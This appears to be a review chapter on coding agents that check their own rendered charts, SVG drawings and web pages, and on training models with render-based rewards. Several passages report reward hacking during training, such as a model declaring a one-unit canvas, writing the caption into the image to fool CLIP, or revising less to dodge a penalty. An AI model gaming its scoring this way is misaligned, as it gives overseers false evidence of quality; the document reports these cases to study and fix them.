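The number of looks matters less than what the model gets out of them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GameCraft-Bench*, had coding agents build 140 small games in the Godot game engine and counted the screenshots they took:

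| Model | Screenshots per game | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 21.4 | 30.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.9 | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.9 | 39.5% |

GPT-5.5 looked at screenshots about a tenth as often as Kimi-K2.6 and still built better games, so a long list of screenshots in an agent's log is poor evidence that the result is good. Kimi-K2.6 might still have scored lower without screenshots. In one strategy game, it found misplaced units and missing highlights by looking at the rendered screen. The models differ in too many other ways to tell from the table whether screenshots help.

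### How many rounds to pay for

Another round of revision is worthwhile if its expected gain, multiplied by what a point of quality is worth to the user, exceeds its cost. Sansford and colleagues' figures for Sonnet 4.5 give a rough estimate of how quickly the required value of a point rises. If the first round's gain only just covers its cost, a point would have to be worth about eight times as much to justify the second round, and about 23 times as much to justify the third.

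For a plot or a still page, a reasonable default is one round of revision, followed by another look in case the revision broke something. A second round makes sense if the new image has a specific fault that the agent or the user can point to, such as "the legend covers the March bar". With a strong model, a general wish for a better design is a poor reason to continue, because judges report faults even on clean pages and each rewrite risks damage. Two or three rounds are easier to justify for a weak first draft, or for an animation if the agent watches a recording of it.

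In ordinary code repair, a test can show when to stop. *Feedback Over Form* found that small models broke more programs than they fixed in every forced extra round, but stopping as soon as a program passed preserved the gains. A picture has no such test, so the agent should save each version with its render and go back to the earlier one if the revision is no better. If the same fault remains after two rounds, the model probably can't see it or can't connect it to the code. Taking a measurement, starting over or asking a person is then a better use of money than a third screenshot.

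Under this rule, the agent looks at the twelve-month chart twice and edits it once. In the first image, the month names run together, so the agent shortens them to three letters. In the second, all twelve are readable, and the agent should stop if nobody can name a fault.

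## Tools that compare images and locate the fault

A screenshot can show that a button is too low, but not which of several hundred lines of code put it there. Models also often miss faults in their own renders. According to *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026), even the best text-oriented repair agents have fix rates in the low tens of percent for software defects that are visible only on screen. Systems that do better turn the picture into text or a structured description, narrow the search to the affected area, and render the program again after each change.

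### A second model that answers questions about images

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call their approach Vision-as-a-Tool. The coding agent can still look at images itself, if it has vision, but it can also send five kinds of request to a second vision-language model:

| Call | Example of a question | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Describe (`transcribe`) | How is this page organised? | A nested outline of its regions, without positions or colours |
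| Locate (`grep`) | Where is the "Join" button? | A box around each match |
| Inspect (`inspect`) | What is in this region? | The exact text with its type style and colour, or a description of the picture |
| Check (`align`) | Does this region contain the words "Join the club"? | Yes or no |
| Compare (`diff`) | How does the render differ from the target? | A list of differences, most prominent first |

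The agent decides which tool calls to make and when. A comparison can also return two boxes for each fault, one in the target image and one in the render, because a misplaced element is in a different spot in each.

The tests covered 100 complicated layouts (web pages, posters, magazine pages and slides), 100 detailed SVG drawings and 100 3D objects, which the agent built with scripts for the graphics program Blender. The agent always had a target to copy and could render and revise as often as it liked. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered the extra calls. The table shows the LPIPS difference between the final render and the target, where lower is closer, without and then with the five calls:

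| Coding model | Pages | SVG drawings | 3D objects | Output tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.460 → 0.297 | 0.376 → 0.261 | 0.235 → 0.127 | 14,000 → 63,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.164 → 0.141 | 0.109 → 0.100 | 0.121 → 0.063 | 24,000 → 62,000 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.149 → 0.094 | 0.094 → 0.078 | 0.084 → 0.057 | 148,000 → 292,000 |

The calls improved every measure Yang and colleagues used, for these three models and for GPT-5.5. The gain was small for GPT-5.6 Sol's SVG drawings but large for its 3D objects, where the LPIPS difference fell by almost half.

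Part of the gain may come from extra work. Each agent stopped when it judged the picture complete, and agents with the calls worked longer. Across the four models and three tasks, they wrote about two to six times as many tokens as agents without the calls, not counting Gemini's. Without the calls, GLM-5.3-Flash wrote by far the most tokens and also had the best results. On 3D objects, two GPT models already did better with the calls than without them after the same number of renders, but they may have done more work between renders. A fairer test would give agents the same number of tokens with and without the calls.

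Some of the gain remains without help from a model with better vision. When GPT-6 Astra played both roles on the SVG drawings, its LPIPS difference still fell from 0.057 to 0.047. The form of the questions also matters. When GPT-5.6 Sol used its own words to question the same Gemini model about the 3D objects, with some examples to follow, the difference fell from 0.121 to 0.103, about a third of the improvement from the five fixed calls.

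The calls also let a text-only model copy images. GLM-5.2 has no vision, so it could not do these tasks at all without them. To save money, Yang and colleagues ran it on only 50 cases per task. These are the LPIPS differences on the same 50:

| Coding model | Pages | SVG drawings | 3D objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, own vision only | 0.213 | 0.155 | 0.147 |
| GPT-5.5 with the five calls | 0.181 | 0.125 | 0.081 |
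| GLM-5.2 with the five calls | 0.203 | 0.122 | 0.125 |

With the calls, GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5 working without them on 23 of the 26 scores across the three tasks. However, it made 733 calls per page and wrote about 686,000 tokens, 13 times as many as GPT-5.5. For each SVG drawing, it wrote almost two million tokens, 64 times as many as GPT-5.5, and ran about 2,500 shell commands. The workspace included image-processing libraries, so some of those commands may have measured pixels directly, and the better scores may not be due entirely to the second model's answers.

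### A computed difference tied to the code

*LiveWorkspace* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relies less on a model's judgement. The system describes the design and the current page as two structured lists in the same format. Each list records how the elements are grouped, how they are arranged within each group, and each element's position, size, text and colour.

The design is only an image, so the system extracts its details with text recognition and colour analysis, and uses GPT-5.2 to work out how the elements are grouped. It gets the current page's positions and styles from the browser. It then matches elements in the design to elements on the page, first by identical text and otherwise by how much their boxes overlap, and computes the differences. It ignores small differences, so it reports an element's position, for example, only if the centre is more than 12 pixels out of place.

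Finally, LiveWorkspace links each element on the page to the HTML that produced it. It does this while the model is working, whereas other researchers have trained models on visual differences paired with code edits.

In one experiment, GPT-5.2 had a single round to repair the same first drafts of Design2Code pages with different kinds of feedback. Fidelity is the average of the benchmark's five scores for blocks, text, position, colour and CLIP similarity:

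| Feedback | Faults repaired | Fidelity (out of 100) | Newly faulty elements per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | – | 91.2 | – |
| Screenshot | 34.0% | 91.6 | 14.6 |
| Detected text, regions and colours, unorganised | 41.2% | 89.8 | 13.7 |
| Both structured lists | 11.8% | 90.0 | 2.4 |
| Both lists and their difference | 46.3% | 91.9 | 4.9 |
| Both lists, their difference and the code location | 53.8% | 93.1 | 5.1 |

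The model repaired only 11.8% of the faults when it had to compare the two lists itself, although they contain everything needed to find the differences. Giving it the computed differences raised this to 46.3%, and adding the code location raised it to 53.8%.

The repair rates favour LiveWorkspace somewhat, because the system counts faults with the same comparison that it uses for feedback. A separate program measures fidelity, where LiveWorkspace's advantage over a screenshot is 1.5 points. The 14.6 new faults per page are probably less serious than they sound. If one edit makes a heading 15 pixels taller, everything below it moves past the 12-pixel limit and counts as newly faulty. That would explain how fidelity could rise slightly despite the new faults.

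The lists contain errors too. When Xiao and colleagues checked the lists made from screenshots, 93% of the recovered text was exact, but only 41% of the sizes were within tolerance. Some reported size differences are therefore mistakes in the target list, and a model that follows them will spoil a correct element. In a manual check of 250 elements, only 73% of the links to the code led to a place where someone could make the change without searching further (84% for text and 60% for other elements). A typical error was a link to the container around a piece of text instead of the text itself.

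These links still helped, perhaps because the model also had the full code and could ignore a wrong link. A wrong location does more harm when the model has to follow it. In Sun and colleagues' ScreenProof test, GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 55% of the faults when it had to follow Gemini 4 Argon's findings, and 72% when Gemini only chose which pages to send for repair. With the true location, GPT-6.1 Sol repaired no more faults than without any hint, but it no longer altered any of the 40 clean pages.

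Exact numbers help only if they come from a measurement, because a pixel value that a weak model estimates from a screenshot can be wrong. Xiong and colleagues compared fault descriptions that small Qwen models wrote for themselves with descriptions by GPT-5.4. The Qwen descriptions gave a specific number or colour in 35% to 46% of cases, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4's. But the Qwen models repaired pages better with GPT-5.4's descriptions, which were mostly about the overall layout and the relations between regions.

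### A button 24 pixels too low

Suppose a page has a paragraph that ends 376 pixels from the top, followed by a "Join" button. The top edge of the button is at 400 pixels in the design but at 424 on the page.

A correct comment on the screenshot might be "The Join button is too low and should be closer to the text above it," but the model still has to guess how far to move the button and find the cause. The compare call in Vision-as-a-Tool can add a box around the button in each image. It gives positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000, whatever the size of the image. If the button is 24 pixels too low, the error is about 27 units on a page 900 pixels high, which should be easy to detect, but only 4 units on a page 6,000 pixels high.

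A structured difference like LiveWorkspace's would look roughly like this, where the numbers in brackets are the left edge, top edge, width and height in the design:

```
container at (480, 200, 320, 248):
  height: target=248 current=272
  gap: target=24 current=48
"Join" at (560, 400, 160, 48):
  position.y: target=400 current=424
  source: line 31, .join
```

All three differences are 24 pixels, which suggests a single cause. The gap above the button is 48 pixels instead of 24, and line 31 contains the rule that sets it. The repair is one line of CSS:

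```css
.join { margin-top: 24px; }  /* was 48px */
```

Before making this change, the model should check what is below the button. If a notice there is also 24 pixels too low, the extra margin has probably pushed both down, and the new margin corrects both. If the notice is already in the right place, the new margin would pull it 24 pixels too high. In that case, the model can keep the old margin and move only the button:

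```css
.join { position: relative; top: -24px; }
```

Unlike the comment on the screenshot, the list of differences shows which repair is right, because it includes the notice only if the notice is out of place. However, LiveWorkspace would not have reported the button's position if the button had been only 10 pixels too low.

### Repairing a figure part by part

Long SVG files present a similar problem, since a diagram for a scientific paper can contain hundreds of shapes and labels. In *Figures as Programs*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) divide such a diagram into two to four parts, divide those again where necessary, and write a short piece of SVG for each. A critic model checks the code and render of each part as soon as it is drawn. For each fault, it must name the element responsible and give a specific repair. Another model then changes only the named elements. Faults that remain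 after three rounds are passed to the larger part containing the one just checked, where there is more room to move things.

The critic also has a list of rules, each pairing a recognisable fault with its repair. Liu and colleagues built the list beforehand by having the critic examine figures from another benchmark. The system's prompts contain similar rules. One requires every arrow to be at least 20 units long, because the head of a shorter arrow can cover the whole line. If two connected boxes are only 12 units apart, the model must move the second box, and everything that depends on it, 8 units further away. It may not shrink the arrowhead instead.

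In a test on a sample of figures, a model judge gave the full system an average of 8.38 out of 10. Removing the stored rules lowered the score to 4.43, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the rules help the critic find and repair recurring errors. But removing the whole check-and-repair loop, including the critic that uses the rules, lowered the score only to 7.86. A critic without rules would therefore have to be much worse than no critic at all. It could be worse if it damages good figures, but it is hard to see why that would lower the scores for content even more than those for layout. Until someone repeats the test on a larger sample, the drop of almost four points is weak evidence that the rules help.

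Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found much smaller gains in *SciDiagramEdit*. They collected 364 pairs of figures from successive versions of research papers and had a model derive editing rules by comparing its own attempts with the authors' revisions. One rule is to trim the canvas after rearranging panels to remove blank bands. Another forbids the editing model from relying on a single judgement of its own that a figure "looks done", because this was the most common cause of failed edits. With the rules, GPT-5.5's edits matched or beat the authors' versions on appearance in 51.5% of comparisons, up from 46.6%. On following the instruction, they did so in 75.6%, up only slightly from 74.5%. This work cost about $20,000 in total, but other people can reuse the finished rules without repeating the experiments.

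### When the tools are not worth their cost

A stronger model may be a simpler way to get the same result. With GPT-5.2, the full LiveWorkspace system scored 93.6 on Design2Code and 83.2 on a second set of pages, ScreenBench. As a control, GPT-5.2 revised from screenshots with the same number of model calls and scored 91.8 and 81.2. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.2 and 83.4 in a single attempt without the system. Someone who can use Opus 4.8 gains little by building the system around GPT-5.2, though the system might improve Opus 4.8 too.

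Repeated repairs also add little after the first round. On 50 pages, LiveWorkspace raised fidelity from 90.7 to about 92.2 in the first round, and fidelity stayed there for four more. The initial comparison adds fairly little time, since describing the design and writing the first draft took an estimated 42 seconds per page, compared with 33 seconds for writing the page directly. The extra calls in Vision-as-a-Tool are harder to justify for a simple page, where an ordinary look at the screenshot may be enough. If a person can already see that a button is 24 pixels too low, telling the agent takes almost no effort.

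Vision-as-a-Tool and LiveWorkspace need a reference image, so they mainly suit copies that must match a design closely. Most requests don't come with one. A user who asks for "a page for our club" has no picture showing where the button belongs, and a chart drawn from new data has no earlier render to match. The system in *Figures as Programs* works without a reference because its critic applies general rules, but such rules can't determine whether a gap should be 24 or 48 pixels.

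An existing page can serve as the reference for later changes. LiveWorkspace applies the user's instruction to its list of what is on the page, then repairs the code until the page matches the edited list. In 100 test edits, such as recolouring the bottom card in a stack, it changed the right element and left similar ones alone 93% of the time, compared with 41% when the model edited the code directly. The test pages were deliberately confusing, with cards ordered differently in the code than on screen, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages. A user without such a system can save a screenshot of each approved version, ask the agent to compare the next version with it, and check any difference they did not ask for.

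## Training a model on its own renders

Every screenshot, measurement and extra model call in a repair loop adds computation to a request. Developers can instead do the rendering once, during training, so that the model writes better code on its first attempt. Sansford and colleagues did this indirectly by training a small model on pages that their critic loop had improved. More direct methods score the renders of the model's own code and use the scores to train it.

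### Why reference code is not enough

The usual way to teach a model to draw is *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers collect pictures together with the code that drew them, and train the model to reproduce the code. For a picture *x* and reference code *y*₁, …, *y*_T, training lowers the loss

L = −Σ ln p(*y*_t | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_{t−1}).

This loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to each token of the reference code. Suppose the reference drawing of a house has the base of its roof at y = 80, and the model gives the token "80" a probability of 0.5. That token adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the loss, whether the other half of the probability goes to "81", which would put the roof one unit too low and hardly anyone would notice, or to "18", which would put it near the top of the picture. The loss also penalises code that draws the same picture in another way, such as a file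 that lists two shapes that don't overlap in the opposite order.

During this training the model always continues from correct code, so it never practices continuing from its own mistakes. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* that models trained this way often invent shapes or get stuck in loops on complicated pictures, and attribute these failures to the lack of visual feedback.

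Training normally adjusts a model's weights using *gradients*, which show how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. A language model can't be trained this way on the error in its rendered picture, because it picks coordinates such as "80" or "81" as separate tokens, and a gradient can't pass through that choice. The renderer would also have to supply gradients. DiffVG, a special SVG renderer, can compute how a picture changes as a point moves by a tiny distance, but browsers and matplotlib don't supply gradients.

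### Favouring the better attempts

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it needs only a score for each finished picture, the *reward*. The projects described below mostly use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several programs for the same request, a renderer draws them, and a scoring program or a model judge gives each render a reward *R*_i. With *G* programs in the group, the advantage of program *i* is its reward minus the group's mean:

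*A*_i = *R*_i − (1/*G*) Σ *R*_j.

Here are four attempts at the twelve-month sales chart, with invented rewards:

| Program | Render | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, because the script crashes | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | Month names overlap | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Upright names, cut off at the bottom | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 4 | Short names, all readable | 0.9 | +0.4 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Training makes the tokens of program 4 more likely, those of program 3 slightly more likely, and those of program 1 less likely, and it does not adjust those of program 2. Some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.32 here, so program 4 would get an advantage of about 1.2. A cap on how far one update can change the probabilities limits the influence of a single lucky group.

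Every token in a program gets the same advantage, so the line that imports matplotlib gets as much credit as the line that shortens the month names. The method also provides no training signal when all the rewards are equal, such as when all four scripts crash. Developers therefore usually start with supervised fine-tuning. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to copy images as SVG, reinforcement learning alone lowered its pixel error from 23.1 to 14.2. Supervised training alone lowered it to 8.6, and supervised training followed by reinforcement learning lowered it to 4.4.

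### Rewards for an SVG drawing

For the reinforcement stage, Rodriguez and colleagues sampled 64 programs for each of 16,000 images, about a million renders in total. Their reward is a weighted sum of pixel distance, similarity and code length.

For pixel distance, the scoring program rescales both images to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and then computes

*R*_img = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ (*x*_i − *y*_i)²,

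with a floor at −1. For images on this scale, the formula is equivalent to 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of pixels. A perfect copy scores 1, and a copy with a correlation of 0.5 scores 0. Like ordinary pixel error, this reward punishes small shifts, and a thin line drawing whose ink just misses the original's scores −1. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore added a second version that compares only the edges in the two images, after thickening and blurring them, so that a near miss earns some credit.

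The similarity reward compares how image networks, including CLIP, respond to the two pictures. When the request is in words, there is no picture to copy, but CLIP can compare the drawing with the text. This worked poorly, probably because CLIP was trained mostly on natural images and these drawings consist of simple shapes. Using a vision-language model to check whether the drawing matched the description gave a better signal.

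The length reward discourages bloated files. If the reference has *L* tokens and the model's file has *K*, the reward is

*R*_len = 1 − (max(0, *K* − *L*/2) / *L*)²,

again with a floor at −1. For a reference of 1,000 tokens, a file of 500 tokens scores 1, one of 1,000 scores 0.75 and one of 1,500 scores 0.

Reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's structural similarity from 79 to 89 on a set of difficult drawings. It also reduced the average excess length of the model's files, compared with the references, from about 2,800 tokens to about 250. In tests with a smaller model, the exact mix of rewards mattered less than whether any reward was used. Pixel error was 7.5 without reinforcement learning, between 4.5 and 4.9 with any of the six single rewards or partial combinations, and 4.55 with all the rewards together.

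The model also found ways to raise its reward without drawing better, known as *reward hacking*. An SVG file specifies the size of its own canvas, and the scoring program originally rendered both pictures at that size. The model learned to declare a canvas of one unit by one unit, which shrank both pictures until almost no detail remained to compare, and the score went up. Rodriguez and colleagues fixed this by always rendering at the size of the original image.

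In another case, the model's files became shorter and shorter until its output was unusable. The length formula gives the full score to every file below half the length of the reference, so it doesn't penalize extremely short files. The most stable fix was to give this reward a small weight at first and raise it gradually. When the request was in words, the model wrote the request across the picture. CLIP responds to words in an image, so a picture containing the phrase "a pelican" scores well as a drawing of a pelican. The fix was to delete text elements before scoring and add a stronger judge.

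### A critic that scores web pages

Most requests for web pages come without an image to match, so pixel distance is no help. *ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, as a critic. The critic receives the request, the code and three screenshots, taken when the page has loaded and one and two seconds later, so it can detect some kinds of motion. The coding model can also request advice from the critic and revise the page.

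If any screenshot is invalid, the reward is zero. Without this rule, a page that never opens could still earn points, because the critic also reads the code, which might look plausible.

Some revisions made the page worse even though the advice was good. Li and colleagues first subtracted points for such revisions, but the model began revising less often. This was another case of reward hacking, because it avoided the penalty without improving any pages. They replaced the penalty with a rule that accepts a revision only if it scores higher than the best version so far. Otherwise, the model tries again, up to ten times.

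They tested each addition with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 300 requests, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the pages from 0 to 100:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 21.6 |
| Critic's score as the reward | 24.9 |
| Also zero reward for invalid screenshots | 25.8 |
| Also accept only revisions that improve | 27.9 |

The model had advice from the critic during the test that produced the last score. Without the critic or any screenshots, the same trained model scored 25.4, slightly below the score in the row above, so much of the apparent benefit of the acceptance rule may come from having a critic during the test. Leaving the critic out also cut the average time per request from 123 seconds to 18. In a separate comparison of 100 pages, people preferred the trained model's page in 50 cases and the untrained model's in 20.

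### Training on images without code

A model can also learn from its own renders without any reference code. In *Learning Only with Images*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 1,800 pictures of charts and no code. The model wrote code, received a description of how its render differed from the original, and could revise before a judge scored the result. In the test, it had one attempt and no tools. Its score on ChartMimic, a benchmark for redrawing charts in Python, rose from 38.2 to 64.4, while supervised training on the charts' code reached 60.2.

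Training on images did better than supervised training because more of the model's programs ran: 97.8% produced a chart, compared with 69.0% after supervised training. The supervised model still scored higher for chart type and colour, even though crashes lowered its averages. The reward weights may explain this. Visual similarity had a weight of 0.2, while correct format and working code had 0.8 and use of the rendering tool had 1.0.

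Chen and colleagues also report that on ChartMimic the trained model outperformed the much larger Qwen model that judged it, which scored 47.3. This is possible because recognising a good copy is easier than writing the code for one. But on Plot2Code, a similar benchmark that supplied none of the training images, the judge scored higher, with 5.8 out of 10 to the trained model's 4.4.

### Learning from faults and their repairs

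In *VisRefiner*, Deng, Yao and Zhang (2026) combined supervised training with a reward. They started from 7,000 web pages, introduced faults by rule (such as a wrong colour or a missing sidebar) and added faulty pages that an earlier version of the model had written. Each of the 20,000 examples contains the faulty code, its render, the intended picture and the correct code. After training on these, the model practised repairing its own pages and was rewarded for increasing their CLIP similarity to the target.

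The trained model wrote better pages even when it had only one attempt. Its average across five scores rose from 85.4 to 88.6 on Design2Code, and from 76.7 to 85.6 on a harder set of pages. Most of the gain came from the examples of repairs. On the researchers' own test pages, the model scored 87.5 without training, 88.0 with reinforcement learning alone, 90.8 with the repair examples alone and 92.0 with both. The researchers did not include a model trained on the same pages in the ordinary way, without faults, so part of the gain from the repair examples may come from seeing more web pages of this kind.

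### Rescoring code after seeing the render

Dong's method, Visual-SDPO, addresses the problem that a single reward gives every line of a program the same credit. The model first writes a program from the request alone, and a renderer draws it. The same model then processes the program again with the render added to its input. This second pass recalculates the probability of each possible token at each position, without generating new code.

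Dong calls the model in the first pass the *student* and in the second pass the *teacher*, though both have the same weights. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The gap at each position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p_S ln(p_S / p_T),

where p_S and p_T are the probabilities that student and teacher give to each possible token. Suppose the script for the sales chart has reached the point where it sets the angle of the month names. The student gives 0 degrees a probability of 0.7 and 45 degrees 0.3. The teacher has seen the names collide and gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8), or about 0.58. At a token where the render changes nothing, it is zero.

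The method then concentrates the training on the lines that caused visible faults. A detector marks the faulty regions of the render. To connect them to the code, the software records which line of the script created each element and which box the element occupies. The responsibility of a statement is the largest overlap between any box it drew and any faulty region, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Its weight is

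w = 1 + (α − 1) × responsibility,

where α sets the maximum weight.

Suppose a chart's legend covers 120 by 80 pixels (9,600 in total), and the detector marks a region of 100 by 60 pixels (6,000) inside it where the legend hides some bars. The line of code that draws the legend has a responsibility of 6,000 / 9,600, or 0.625. If α is 5, its weight is 1 + 4 × 0.625 = 3.5. A line that draws nothing, such as an import, keeps a weight of 1. In a script with ten lines of equal length and no other faults, the legend line would get 28% of the total weight instead of 10%.

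This arithmetic works less well for a small fault in a large element. The box around a curve can fill the whole plotting area of a default figure, about 496 by 370 pixels. A faulty region of 50 by 50 pixels then gives a responsibility of only 0.014, so the line that draws the curve gets almost no extra weight. When the fault is a missing call, there is no line to weight. The upright month names ran off the figure because the script didn't call `tight_layout()`, but the extra weight would go to the code for the labels.

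Visual-SDPO also includes a GRPO reward, which is the quality score of the render, or zero if the code fails. Dong compared the complete method with simpler ones, using the same Qwen model with 8 billion parameters throughout:

| Training | Charts (ChartMimic) | Web pages (Design2Code) | Slides (AeSlides) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9 | 72.1 | 49.5 |
| Supervised, on reference code | 73.6 | 77.0 | 52.8 |
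| Teacher that sees the reference code | 77.0 | 78.6 | – |
| Reward only | 76.2 | 80.0 | 58.2 |
| Visual-SDPO | 78.6 | 82.6 | 60.7 |

On charts, training with a teacher given the reference code worked slightly better than training with a reward based on the render, but on web pages the reward worked better. The teacher's advantage on charts makes sense because matplotlib has many exact names and settings to learn. The slide requests had no reference code to give a teacher. Compared with the reward alone, Visual-SDPO gained most on matching and placing the blocks of a page, where a fault is easiest to trace to one element. It matched the final results of reward-only training with about 29% as many practice programs.

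The chart results are the most convincing, because about half of the ChartMimic score comes from GPT-4o's judgments, which were not part of the training reward, and because the share of programs that ran was almost the same with Visual-SDPO as with the reward alone. On web pages and slides, the training reward used the same measures as the test, so the scores may overstate the improvement a person would see. None of the comparisons turns off only the weighting, by setting α to 1, so it isn't clear how much tracing faults adds to the second look.

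The web page scores are also not comparable with those in *VisRefiner*. In that study, an older and smaller Qwen model scored 85.4 on Design2Code without training, compared with 72.1 for the newer one here, which suggests that the set-ups differ.

### When the score can be fooled

Training against a flawed score can make its flaws more visible. Suppose a judge wrongly gives full marks to one in twenty faulty drawings. If a model makes 64 attempts at a picture it can't yet draw, about three will get full marks, and training will favour those. Judges that are good enough to rank finished systems can therefore still be poor sources of reward, especially since many of them pass faulty charts.

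Similarity scores have the same problem. In *Visual-ERM*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) show a redrawn chart with errors in its colour bar, vertical axis and bubble positions. Its similarity to the original is still above 0.99 when measured with DINO, an image network that, like CLIP, largely ignores small shifts. They trained a separate model to list the differences between two images and rate how serious each one is. The reward is higher when the differences are fewer and less serious.

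With this reward, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 67.7 to 79.5 on ChartMimic, compared with 76.5 using a reward based on DINO. Its starting score is almost the same as Dong's, so a better reward may help about as much as Visual-SDPO's second look at the code, though the training data may differ.

The DINO reward levelled off early, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign of reward hacking. This is weak evidence by itself, because a reward also levels off when a model has learned what it can. The DINO reward still produced about three quarters of the gain on these charts. Stronger evidence is that models trained with the older rewards did worse on tables than the supervised model they started from.

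A reward can also come from the plotting library. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) explains that a program can intercept matplotlib's drawing calls and record the exact text, colours and chart type. A judge can't misread these details, but they leave out much of what makes a chart good. For example, the record lists all twelve month names even when they overlap on the page. The system therefore adds a score from a model that compares the images.

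Checking for reward hacking requires a measure that the training didn't use. *CharTide* (2026) reports that the average reward rose even among programs that ran, and concludes that this strongly refutes reward hacking. The rise does show that the model didn't only learn to crash less often. But it doesn't show whether the pictures improved, because the reward would also rise if the model had learned to fool the score. *ViCo* (2026) describes a better check, with GPT-4o as an independent judge. Over 2,000 training steps, twice the usual number, the judge's scores broadly followed the reward, though they fell slightly, from 3.6 to 3.5, after step 1,500.

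*A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* calls reward hacking the central obstacle in this kind of training. Its remedies are to compute rewards from the render, give no reward to code that doesn't render, and accept only revisions that improve. As evidence, it cites a rise in the share of valid renders during ReLook's training, from about 40% to 80%. Li and colleagues attribute that rise mainly to prompts that told the model to write code a browser could display, so the rise doesn't show what effect the zero-reward rule had.

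The survey covers software interfaces but not charts or SVG, where the evidence for its main point is at least as strong. But its remedies are incomplete. The tiny canvas, the request written across the picture and the chart with a DINO similarity above 0.99 all produced valid renders, and their scores were based on those renders. In each case, someone had to look at the pictures to find the problem, and the scoring had to change to fix it.

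### Drawing without looking

The best evidence that a model can learn from pictures it never sees comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, on 16,000 captions without any example drawings. A vision-language model judged each render, and Qwen3-8B received only the resulting reward. On captions of photographs, a judge's score for how well the drawings matched rose from 2.7 to 3.7 out of 5. Training on icon captions instead raised the score for icons from 3.8 to 4.1. The judges in training and testing were two sizes of the same Qwen model and may make the same mistakes, which could make the gain look larger than it is. The drawings still consisted mostly of simple shapes, and the model had trouble with precise curves.

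Training can also improve a first attempt more than one revision with the render in view would. On the harder web pages in *VisRefiner*, the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 85.6 on its first attempt. GPT-4o scored 78.8 on its first attempt and 84.0 after revising once with the render in view. GPT-4o remained ahead on the ordinary pages. All the models trained in these studies have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and a leading model could gain less because it already makes fewer mistakes.

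A model's first attempts can improve without the model predicting how its pictures will look. It may simply have learned to slant long labels every time, even on a figure 12 inches wide, where the month names fit without slanting. The benchmarks score only the finished picture, so they can't distinguish this habit from prediction. An evaluator could test for the difference by asking for the same chart at several widths and checking whether the model slants the labels only when they would otherwise overlap.
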